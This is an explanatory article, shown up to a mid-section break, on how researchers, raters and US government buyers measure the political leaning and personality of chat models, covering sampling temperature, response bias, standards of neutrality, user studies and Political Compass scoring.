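# Political leaning and temperament in chat models, and how they are measured

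## What is being measured in a chat model

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer users in conversation. Researchers, journalists and the companies that make these models give them political questionnaires, personality inventories and writing tasks, then describe the results in words people use for one another, such as liberal, cautious or open-minded. Most of the political tests place most models left of centre, sometimes contradicting how the models describe themselves. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), for instance, found that models placed themselves in the centre, but their answers to individual items were libertarian and left-wing.

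Calling a chat model "liberal" or "open-minded" goes beyond reporting its test score. It implies that the model will show the same tendency next week, under other wordings, and in untested conversations. Whether a score can support that claim depends partly on how the model produces its answers.

### How a chat model produces an answer

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text by adjusting its parameters, often many billions of internal numbers. After pretraining alone, the network continues whatever text it is given. It will extend a socialist pamphlet or a libertarian blog in keeping with the politics of the original, so it is not obvious what its own politics would be.

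Further training turns the network into a chat model that answers users. Developers train it on examples of good replies and usually also on human feedback. People compare alternative replies, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which ones they prefer, and more training makes the chat model more likely to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI also trains its models to follow its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants them to behave. Anthropic has a comparable document, which it calls a constitution. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. A model's makers and raters therefore have several chances to influence its political answers, whether or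 not they have politics in mind.

Even then the answer is not fixed. For each next token the model computes a score z for every candidate, converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one candidate at random. A setting called temperature, T, governs how random the draw is:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely candidate, and at temperature 0 the software always picks that candidate. Suppose a question allows only "agree" or "disagree", and at temperature 1 the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. It will answer "agree" about 69% of the time at temperature 0.5, about 55% at temperature 2, and always at temperature 0. A researcher who asks once at temperature 1 has a 40% chance of recording "disagree". If another asks a hundred times at temperature 0, the answer will be "agree" every time, and the researcher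 may mistake a 60–40 split for a firm conviction. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, makes the related point that the setting that gives the most repeatable answers may be the one least like ordinary use.

The probabilities depend on everything in the model's input, including the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company or developer running the model places before the conversation. A system prompt can instruct the model to be neutral or to play a partisan character. OpenAI commits in *Our approach to the Model Spec* never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. A business that builds on the same model writes its own system prompt, and a researcher who queries the model directly may use none, so tests in these three settings could measure rather different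 things under the same model name.

Earlier turns of the conversation matter in the same way. If a researcher gives a 62-item questionnaire in a single conversation, the model's early answers become part of the text from which it predicts the later ones. Lin points out that this pushes the model toward consistency, so if an accident of phrasing decides the first reply, later replies that agree with it reflect the conversation and tell us little about the model. Some researchers avoid this by starting a new conversation for every item.

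### Position, framing and temperament

Reports of "political bias" tend to conflate three things that a chat model's answers might reveal. The first is position, the option the model picks when a test makes it choose. The second is framing, the choice of facts, words, order and emphasis in its ordinary answers that makes one side of an issue look stronger. The third is temperament, the broad traits of personality and motive, such as openness or deference to authority, that correlate with political views in people.

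Suppose a questionnaire asks a chat model, on a five-point scale, whether the government should admit fewer immigrants, and the model picks the midpoint. Its position is in the centre. A student then asks for an overview of how immigration affects the economy, and the model writes four sentences on growth and tax revenue, then one on wages for low-paid workers. Every sentence is true, but the framing favours the pro-immigration side. Finally, the model fills in a personality inventory and agrees that it follows rules and finishes what it starts, traits that correlate weakly with conservative views in people. A newspaper could call this model neutral, left-leaning or conservative by temperament, and cite a real test result for each label.

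Some real models also lean different ways on different topics. In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had eleven open models write news headlines on ten political topics and four political events. For the ten topics, they checked whether each model's headlines were closer to the ones it wrote on request for supporters of a cause or for its opponents. The models leaned liberal on gun control, same-sex marriage, public education and healthcare reform, but several leaned conservative on immigration. One version of Meta's Llama 2 was closer to the supporters' side on reproductive rights and, by a wider margin, to the opponents' side on immigration. An average over topics would have hidden this split. However, these are old and fairly small models, and the result may reflect the nature of headlines as much as the models' leanings, since much of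 the news about immigration is about crackdowns, whoever writes it.

Bang and colleagues then looked at framing separately, dividing it into content (which aspects of an issue and which people or institutions come up) and style (how positive or negative the text is about them). Models on the same side of an issue could frame it differently. Two sizes of Llama 2 both supported same-sex marriage, but the larger mentioned its legalisation in 32% of the relevant text and the smaller in 15%.

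*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compares models' forced choices with what they write freely. Ten models answered questions on ten contentious topics, both as five-point items and as open questions with replies of up to 50 words. For the seven models whose weights are public, the two sets of scores correlated at .58 and fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of matched cases. The relationship is real but loose, partly because of the grading. Other language models scored the open replies, and in a check they agreed with human raters on the side only 80.5% of the time. They also scored stance, so the comparison misses replies that take no side but still tilt through their framing.

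The practical reason to look beyond a chat model's positions is that users rarely give it a questionnaire. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) criticises survey items for this reason, and also because fixed options limit the political stances a model can express. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that instead uses about 500 ordinary questions on 100 topics, including immigration, with each topic asked about from five political perspectives. The test measures bias on several axes rather than as one left-right score.

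### Why temperament comes into it

A personality test could add to a study of a model's politics because personality and political views are weakly correlated in people. Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Across 232 samples with 575,691 people, openness correlates with conservatism at r = −.145 and conscientiousness at r = .076. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so openness accounts for about 2% of the variation in conservatism and conscientiousness for less than 1%. The correlations are stronger in rich Western democracies than elsewhere, and there is little evidence that openness causes people's politics.

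The direction of these links is still well established. *Political Hearts of Darkness* found correlations broadly in line with those in an earlier meta-analysis by Sibley and colleagues, which pooled 73 studies of 71,895 people from ten countries. *Tell Me Who You Vote for*, a review, reports that people high in openness tend to be less conservative on both social and economic questions, while conscientiousness predicts social conservatism better than economic conservatism. When agreeableness predicts anything, it is mostly support for social justice and redistribution. The review also connects the Big Five with two motives more closely related to politics, right-wing authoritarianism (roughly, deference to authority and convention) and social dominance orientation (a preference for hierarchy between groups).

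The correlations describe how people differ from one another, so a claim that a chat model's temperament goes with its politics needs evidence from models. Even for a person, a high openness score would barely change a sensible guess about how they vote. The score is even less useful for guessing a model's politics, because developers train chat models to be curious, polite and diligent for commercial reasons. Those qualities would raise scores for openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness whatever the model's answers on tax or abortion.

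### From an answer to a trait

To say that a chat model has a trait is to infer it from how the model answered when prompted. A trait here means a tendency that shows up across many situations and wordings, not a single answer. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) similarly say in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that a profile describes a model only to the extent that it reappears when the items, framings or tasks change.

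In psychological measurement, reliability is how consistent a measurement's results are when someone repeats it or varies it slightly, and validity is how well it captures what it is supposed to measure. Lin distinguishes three forms of reliability: stability over time (test–retest), agreement between equivalent versions (parallel forms), and agreement among items that target the same trait (internal consistency). Reliability also limits how much validity anyone can demonstrate. The correlation between a test and an outcome cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, so an inventory with a reliability of .40 can correlate with behaviour at .63 at most, even if the underlying link is perfect. Good human inventories have reliabilities of .70 to .90. High reliability does not guarantee validity. In Lin's example, a clinical thermometer in boiling water gives a perfectly stable but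 wrong reading at the top of its scale.

The inference holds only if the answer is repeatable, meaning that the same question, asked in fresh conversations under the same settings, gives much the same spread of answers. Asking more often gives a better estimate of that spread but does not enlarge the sample of models, and Lin warns against treating 1,000 replies from one model as 1,000 independent participants. The results can also go out of date, because a company can change a model without changing its name. Still, Lin cites work by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores held steady for about four months, across two versions. But instructions to play a particular character changed the same model's scores, which suggests that the stability applied to the model under one standard prompt.

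The answer should also not depend on wording. If a model expresses different views on the same policy when a question says "undocumented migrants" rather than "illegal immigrants", it is hard to say which view is the model's. Such swaps have a modest effect on immigration questions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a gap of 0.28 points on a five-point scale, the smallest of their ten topics, compared with 1.10 for Gaza.

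Scores also depend, less visibly, on whether agreeing with a statement indicates a trait or its opposite. Some respondents tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, a habit called acquiescence, and others tend to disagree. Good inventories therefore include both kinds of statement, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" for anxiety. On a scale from 1 to 5, let F be the average answer to statements of the first kind and R the average for the second. Meyer and colleagues estimate the trait as 3 + (F − R)/2 and the response bias as (F + R)/2 − 3. A model that answers 4 to everything gets a trait score of 3, the midpoint of the scale, and a response bias of +1. If the inventory had included only the worried statements, the same model would have scored 4 and looked consistently anxious across items.

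Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between 56 models on the five personality traits to response bias, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. They studied personality and attitudes to risk, so the figures do not apply directly to political tests, but the same bias could affect them. If the right would endorse most of the statements on a questionnaire, a model that tends to disagree will look left-wing.

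Last, the score has to predict behaviour outside the test. A model that picks restrictive options on immigration should differ visibly from one that doesn't when it drafts a speech or summarises a bill on the subject. For personality, this is the requirement most in doubt. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) traces much of the apparent structure in models' questionnaire answers to items whose wording reveals the trait they target.

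How much of this a researcher needs depends on the claim. "This version, with no system prompt, chose left-of-centre options on this questionnaire" requires little beyond repeatability. "This model leans left" requires all three conditions, but it doesn't require any assumption about an inner life, because a political lean is just the average direction of the answers on a stated scale. Calling the model "anxious" or "open to experience" requires still more. Lin, following the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues, holds that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the thing being measured and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Nobody has shown that a chat model has the continuing self and bodily stakes that human anxiety presupposes.

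A failed test does not prove that a chat model has no dispositions. Meyer and colleagues caution against that conclusion, even though their results are among the most unfavourable to existing inventories. An inventory that asks a chat model whether it likes going to parties may be the wrong instrument.

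## Choosing a standard of political neutrality

A tester who says that a chat model leans left has to decide what counts as neutral. In statistics, bias is the gap between an estimate and the true value, but politics has no agreed true value. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that political scientists therefore avoid the term "political bias" and instead study ideology, the pattern in the positions someone expresses. Most tests of chat models still report a bias, so each assumes a neutral point, whether or not its designers defend it.

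Whether an answer counts as neutral can depend on which standard evaluators choose. Suppose a user asks whether the United States should raise tariffs. The model replies that tariffs protect some jobs but raise prices for consumers, that most economists think broad tariffs make a country poorer overall, and that the government should therefore keep them low.

### Measuring from a midpoint, a public, experts or both sides

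The simplest standard of neutrality is the midpoint of a questionnaire. Anyone can check it, and testers can rank hundreds of models with the same items. A model that disagrees with the statement "The government should raise tariffs to protect domestic industry" is placed off-centre, but the direction depends on the test. The answer is right-wing on a test that equates free markets with the right, but it may be left-wing on one built around today's American parties, because the tariffs are a Republican president's policy. The wording of the items matters too. The same model might also disagree with "The government should abolish all tariffs", which would place it on the other side of the midpoint. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) add an objection of principle in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*: moderate views lie between left and right, but they are a political position themselves.

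A tester can instead measure from the middle of a country's electorate, using polls, or from the positions of its parties. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) used party positions in *Large Means Left*, testing models with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that compares a person's answers with the positions of parties standing for the Bundestag. The models, especially the larger ones, agreed more with left-leaning parties. Such a standard has the advantage of reflecting real political choices in a particular country. Support for a tax-funded health service, for example, is mainstream in Britain and left-wing in the United States. But the standard shifts when voters change their minds. If American voters turned against tariffs, a model's answer criticising tariffs would count as more centrist even if its wording stayed the same. A majority can also be wrong about facts, such as how tariffs affect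 prices.

Expert consensus handles that problem better. The model's claims about prices and national income meet this standard because they report what most economists think. Its advice to keep tariffs low goes further, since economics alone can't settle how much a steelworker's job is worth in higher prices for everyone else. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would separate factual claims from value judgments. They want developers to train models to a fixed minimum standard of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to allow for different values beyond it. It is hard to decide what that minimum should cover, especially when experts disagree or later change their minds.

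A standard of equal treatment doesn't require finding a political centre. One version applies within a single answer, which should present each side's case fairly. The tariff answer fails this test because it gives the case for protection half a sentence and then argues against it. Another version compares answers to different requests, so the same model would pass if it wrote equally good speeches for and against tariffs. This is close to what Anthropic calls even-handedness. Fisher and colleagues distinguish two further standards. Under "uniform neutrality" a model gives everyone much the same answer, whatever information it has about them, while under "reflective neutrality" each user gets a model that shares their leanings. A developer could call either policy neutral, but a single product could not follow both.

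The main drawback of presenting both sides is false balance, where a weak claim gets the same space as a strong one. Someone also has to decide which questions have two sides. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, re-examines a Washington Post test that counted how often ChatGPT gave arguments from both left and right. The post excludes questions built around fringe positions, such as one about military conquest, and keeps only those where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans the right-leaning one. This rule is sensible, but it again makes the electorate's views the standard for what deserves balance. The prompt also affected the results. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 62.0% without the system prompt's 30-word limit, and 34.0% without any system prompt.

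### Asking users from both parties

A tester can also let the people who read the answers judge whether they are neutral. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford did this in 2025, with 30 political questions and 24 models from eight companies. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers head to head and made 180,126 evaluations. The topics included tariffs, gun control, school vouchers and defunding the police. Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that raters picked the more biased answer, or said that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of any bias.

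*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in models from all eight companies and Democrats in models from seven, and Republicans thought the slant was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. xAI's had the second largest, even though the company advertises its commitment to unbiased output. Google's and DeepSeek's models were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

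On the study's scale, zero means no slant and negative scores mean a slant towards Democrats. Fox Business reports that OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17, with a Democratic slant on 27 topics and none on the other three. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02. Raters thought it favoured Democrats on six topics, Republicans on three and neither on 21. These scores summarise raters' reactions, so they don't measure a model's position on tariffs or its distance from the median voter.

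The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. The new answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex", and raters found them less slanted and of higher quality. Raters also trusted these answers more and were more willing to use the model that wrote them. The Polarization Research Lab adds that the instruction reduced perceived left-leaning bias particularly among Republicans. Harrison gives the death penalty as an example. An Alibaba model's answer supported abolition because execution allows no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters thought it leaned left. Under the neutral instruction, a Google model's answer included strong arguments from both sides and mentioned that the states remained divided. If one instruction can do this, much of the perceived slant comes from how models answer by default, and they can answer differently.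 Raters may also simply reward hedging.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later run on the major models released by late summer 2025. Raters placed all of them except Gemini noticeably to the left, with xAI's Grok furthest left. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models, so Republican grievance alone is unlikely to explain the result. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that looked unslanted, so they were not just rewarding agreement.

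But Hall concedes that what readers perceive as neutral may not be true. This is less of a problem for the death penalty, where people can accept the same facts and weigh them differently, than for tariffs, where part of the dispute is the factual question of who pays. Perceptions are also easy to shift. In an experiment in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Republicans were initially more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. After participants received messages presenting ChatGPT as biased against their own side, this perception became more common in both parties, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall hid the models' names, which should have prevented such reputation effects. But raters' expectations about politics could still change over time, and Westwood called neutrality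 "a moving target" at a Hoover Institution event.

### Neutrality as balanced approval

A low perceived slant can also come from an evasive or useless answer. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, try to rule this out with a stricter definition. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval that an answer y receives from the two sides of an issue, each from 0 to 1. They first discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, P. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval:

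y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P

A refusal that both sides rate at 0.3 has no gap between its ratings, but it would not count as neutral if some other answer got 0.6 from each side.

To test this, 7,434 Americans rated answers to 200 prompts on 20 issues. The researchers adapted the prompts from Reddit posts, many of them politically charged, and grouped raters by their position on each issue instead of by party. On average, the more liberal side rated GPT 5.4's default answers 0.72 and the more conservative side rated them 0.60. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick leaned the same way by smaller margins. Grok 4.1 was almost even, at 0.61 and 0.60, but its answers reached the frontier on only 5% of issues. On the rest, another answer would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. Its average also hid differences between issues, as its answers leaned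 towards the liberal side on abortion and universal basic income and towards the conservative side on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

The most successful format was a short paragraph for each side, followed by an acknowledgement of the trade-offs. GPT 5.4, told to write this way, averaged 0.69 from liberals and 0.68 from conservatives, and gave the best answer by the study's definition on 60% of issues. People gave answers written entirely from their own side about 0.75, so the balanced answers scored less than 10% lower on average. Among conservatives, the gap on abortion was 26%. Some participants objected to balance itself, including one who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

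This standard would require the tariff answer to make a fuller case for protection if that gained the approval of tariff supporters without losing the approval of too many opponents. It would not directly require the claim about prices to be true. Stray and colleagues suspect that the need to satisfy opponents will discourage falsehoods, but they deliberately chose issues that depend on values, so their results can't show whether it does.

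### The argument that a left lean is inevitable

Each of these standards treats a lean as something a developer could reduce. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that reducing it would conflict with training models to be helpful, harmless and honest. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and discrimination, which is a priority of progressive politics. Developers' guidelines don't explicitly include loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. Honesty means following the evidence on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, where denial is more common on the far right. The paper also cites evidence that training for truthfulness shifts models left. If all this is right, a model that meets its developers' aims will lean left, and correcting the lean will make it less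 harmless or less honest. For example, a model that gave fringe claims equal weight would look neutral but be less truthful.

The honesty argument is convincing for factual disputes. A model that treats climate change as an open question to score zero has become worse. But it doesn't extend to how high taxes should be or whether the state may execute murderers, and a model can accept every relevant fact without taking a side on either. Kazeev and Phan's position allows for this, since it protects accuracy and leaves room for a wide range of values. The Manhattan Institute likewise recommends accurate, fact-based content and neutrality on lawful normative views.

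Harmlessness is a weaker foundation, because someone has to decide what counts as harm. To an opponent of abortion, a model that helps a user arrange one is doing serious harm. Hagendorff accepts that conservatives have other moral priorities and that developers have left them out. That explains why existing models might lean left, but it shows that the lean is more a choice by developers than a necessity. Stray and colleagues' results on hate speech also fit the argument badly. Most of the models' default answers on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech got more approval from the conservative side, although preventing it is one of Hagendorff's main examples of harm avoidance. Perhaps the models were just describing American law, which protects most hate speech.

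Hagendorff's supporting evidence is mostly about people and governments, such as the link between openness and left-wing views and the tendency of left-of-centre governments to reduce inequality. Even if these correlations are sound, they are weak evidence about the effects of training a language model. Hagendorff also acknowledges that many tests of political bias have poor methods, but finds the number of studies that agree on a left lean convincing. Studies that share a flaw can agree because of it. Hagendorff's view that the lean mostly enters after pretraining is also disputed. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) presents alignment training as a shallow layer over partisan structure that it leaves intact.

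Fisher and colleagues accepted that perfect neutrality is impossible a few months before Hagendorff did, but they drew a different conclusion. They argue that developers still have reason to make a model more neutral, particularly when it might influence what its users think. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it, each with a drawback. Refusing to answer is clear and fair but unhelpful. Presenting all reasonable views informs the user but risks overload and false balance. Labelling a slanted answer as slanted leaves the user in control, though the slant can still influence them. They also suggest aiming for diversity across all the models people use, so that no single one has to be neutral.

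### What US government buyers require

Federal agencies now have to judge neutrality when they buy a language model. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set two principles for these purchases. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This last rule concerns intent and disclosure, so a model could lean measurably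 without its developer breaking it. The principles include no test, and the order left it to the White House budget office to tell agencies how to apply them.

The budget office's director did so on 11 December 2025. Under the guidance from Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

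- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises such matters as training, risks and test scores
- resources that help users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

For some uses, an agency can also ask about system prompts, content filters, training done abroad and changes made to comply with foreign regulations. It can ask for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, and Vought gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example. Under the guidance, agencies should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. They should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. The guidance is not binding for national security systems and lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. It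 sets no benchmark or passing score, and Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, then tried to write the principles into a contract clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies objected to vague terms in the June 2026 draft, such as "unbiased AI principles", and to being held responsible for models they did not control. In *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (CGP, 2026), a contractors' coalition explained that most of its members integrate or use other companies' models and "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's probabilistic system does, and urged the agency to withdraw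 the rule.

The agency issued a milder clause around 1 October 2026, mandatory from 19 October, that dropped the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The contractor must also report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend the model at any time.

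The clause relieved some critics but did not end the argument about testing. Although the agency removed the list of "unbiased AI principles", contractors must still supply related documentation and testing methods on request, according to Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said the changes reflected how "unworkable" the requirement was, technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

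The Pentagon kept closer to the original wording. Harper reports that its memo of 20 October 2026 calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and provides three templates. Staff use one to decide how much transparency a purchase needs. Another lists the documentation vendors must submit with their proposals, and the third contains contract language. Components can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. Vendors must therefore give the Pentagon enough information to judge compliance, but the amount depends on the system and on how close the vendor is to the model's developer.

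An agency can check whether a vendor has supplied a model card or reported a change on time. It can also test for a lean, as the user studies did, but it must first decide what counts as neutral and how far a model may deviate from that. The federal rules specify neither, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both claim to have followed the rules. For example, a buyer who compared Grok 4.1's average approval from each political side would find almost no lean, but a buyer who looked at each issue separately would find several leans, in both directions.

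## Placing a model on a political scale

Placing a chat model on a political scale requires a set of questions and a rule that turns the answers into a position. Many studies take both from the Political Compass Test, a public website with 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people" and "All authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The site gives them two coordinates between −10 and +10, one for economics (left to right) and one for social questions (libertarian to authoritarian). The statements have hardly changed since 2001.

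### How the Political Compass Test scores an answer

The site keeps its scoring rule secret. For *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues worked it out by submitting 372 sets of random answers and recording the resulting coordinates. They fitted a linear model to 322 sets and used it to predict the coordinates of the other 50, with a typical error of about 0.003 points. The rule is therefore almost certainly a sum in which each answer adds a fixed amount to one axis, whatever the other answers are.

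Eighteen statements count towards the economic axis and 43 towards the social one. The remaining statement, about whether a free market requires restrictions on monopolies, counts towards neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average and the social coordinate by 0.47. The larger economic weights offset the smaller number of statements, so both axes are about 20 points wide (18 × 1.11 and 43 × 0.47).

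The economic score is more affected by chance than the social score because it is based on fewer statements, each with more weight. If a model picked its answers at random, the variance of its score would be 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis (standard deviations of about 2.0 and 1.2 points). It would land more than two points from the centre in roughly three runs in ten on the economic axis and about one in ten on the social axis. A single economic score of −2 is therefore weak evidence of a lean.

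The social axis has a different weakness. Agreement counts as left-wing on nine of the economic statements and right-wing on the other nine, but the social statements split 12 to 31. A model that answered "strongly disagree" to every statement, regardless of content, would score about zero on the economic axis but 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis.

Researchers who can see a model's probabilities don't have to rely on one answer per statement. Debevc and colleagues read off the probability of each of the four answers and calculated the expected coordinate, which is the average score the model would get over very many runs:

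C = Σ(q) Σ(k) p(q,k) × w(q,k)

Here p(q,k) is the probability that the model gives answer k to statement q, and w(q,k) is the number of points that answer adds to the model's score on the axis, measured so that random answering averages zero. The score is averaged over 300 versions of the prompt because it shifts with the wording.

The table works through three economic statements. The weights and probabilities are invented, and both run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

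| Statement | Invented weights | Invented probabilities | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The freer the market, the freer the people | −0.6, −0.2, +0.2, +0.6 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.25, 0.05 | −0.14 |
| The rich are too highly taxed | −0.5, −0.2, +0.2, +0.5 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10, 0.00 | −0.34 |
| Land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold | +0.6, +0.2, −0.2, −0.6 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 | +0.04 |

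The three contributions add up to −0.44. If the other 15 economic statements averaged the same, the model would score −2.64, which is left of centre, even though it leans slightly right on land and would endorse the free-market slogan 30% of the time. A researcher who recorded only the most likely answer to each statement would get −0.5 for these three and −3.0 for the whole axis, which is also a correct summary of the model.

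### Early results with ChatGPT

Researchers began giving ChatGPT political questionnaires soon after its release in late 2022. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) described its orientation as "pro-environmental, left-libertarian". *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) reviews several other early studies. Motoki and colleagues had ChatGPT take the Political Compass Test with no assigned role, then as a Democrat and as a Republican. Its default answers were closer to those it gave as a Democrat. David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political tests, and its answers leaned progressive on 14 of them.

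In 2024 Rozado extended this work to 24 models and eleven tests, and the conversational models again tended to give left-of-centre answers, so the lean was unlikely to be peculiar to OpenAI. However, Dormuth and colleagues point out that many early studies gave each test only once, which is not enough to distinguish a consistent lean from chance.

### Twenty-six models on three questionnaires

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models the Political Compass Test and two other online questionnaires, SapplyValues (46 items) and 8Values (70 items). They ran each test ten times, clearing the conversation between runs and keeping the temperature at 0.7. On the Political Compass Test, 25 of the 26 models had average scores in the left-libertarian quarter. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was left-wing on economics but slightly authoritarian.

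The models differed considerably, as this selection of average scores shows. On SapplyValues, positive scores mean more support for authority and more progressive cultural views.

| Model | Compass: economic | Compass: social | Sapply: authority | Sapply: progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.54 | −7.79 | +1.30 | +7.41 |
| GPT-5 | −5.39 | −6.07 | +1.67 | +5.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.62 | −5.51 | +1.40 | +3.81 |
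| DeepSeek V3 | −4.12 | −4.09 | +0.93 | +3.44 |
| GPT-4o | −2.81 | −4.90 | +0.17 | +4.97 |
| Command R | −1.42 | +0.58 | +0.10 | +2.72 |
| Grok 4 | −0.44 | −5.81 | −4.43 | +5.88 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the furthest from the centre on both axes of the compass. Oddly, an experimental version of the same model had almost no perceived slant in the 2025 user ratings. The versions may have differed, and the tasks did too. Users rated written answers to political questions, while in the audit the model had to pick one of four options and was not allowed to explain its choice.

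Models that scored further left economically on the compass also did so on 8Values and SapplyValues, with correlations of .92 and .91. The economic lean is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one website's statements.

The social scores are more troublesome. On the compass, 25 models were libertarian, but on SapplyValues 21 of the 26 were on the authority side, mostly by a small margin. The correlation between the two scales was close to zero. The compass's social axis did correlate with the SapplyValues scale for cultural progressivism, at between .64 and .72 depending on the calculation, and all 26 models were on the same side of that scale. So a chat model that scores as "libertarian" on the compass has probably given progressive answers on subjects such as race, religion and the family, but has not necessarily shown any distrust of the state.

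Grok 4 was the only one of the 26 models to score right of centre on economics on both SapplyValues and 8Values, and on SapplyValues it had by far the strongest preference for liberty over authority. Sakhawat and colleagues also tested seven models under ten phrasings of the instruction. Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.03 on the compass's economic axis and was the only model in the whole study in the right-libertarian quarter. The other six models in this test were all on the left.

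Models that companies offer only through their own services were more culturally progressive than models with public weights, averaging 4.54 against 2.58 on SapplyValues. The difference is large, but the significance test treated the 110 runs in each group as independent, though they came from far fewer models. The cause is also unclear, because the two groups differ in developer, size and training as well as in access. The models date from around 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

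### American survey questions by topic

The compass gives one score for a wide range of subjects. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead took questions from American opinion surveys and sorted them by how sharply they divide the parties. Four topics were highly polarised: the presidential election, immigration, abortion, and which party handles particular issues better. Five others, including climate change, discrimination and foreign policy, were less polarised. The researchers tested 43 models from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East, released between April 2023 and September 2024.

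Each model answered every question ten times, with the options in varying order. For the polarised topics, the researchers classed answers as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral, then combined the direction of the answers with their consistency:

B = (D − R)/N × (1 − H/log₂3)

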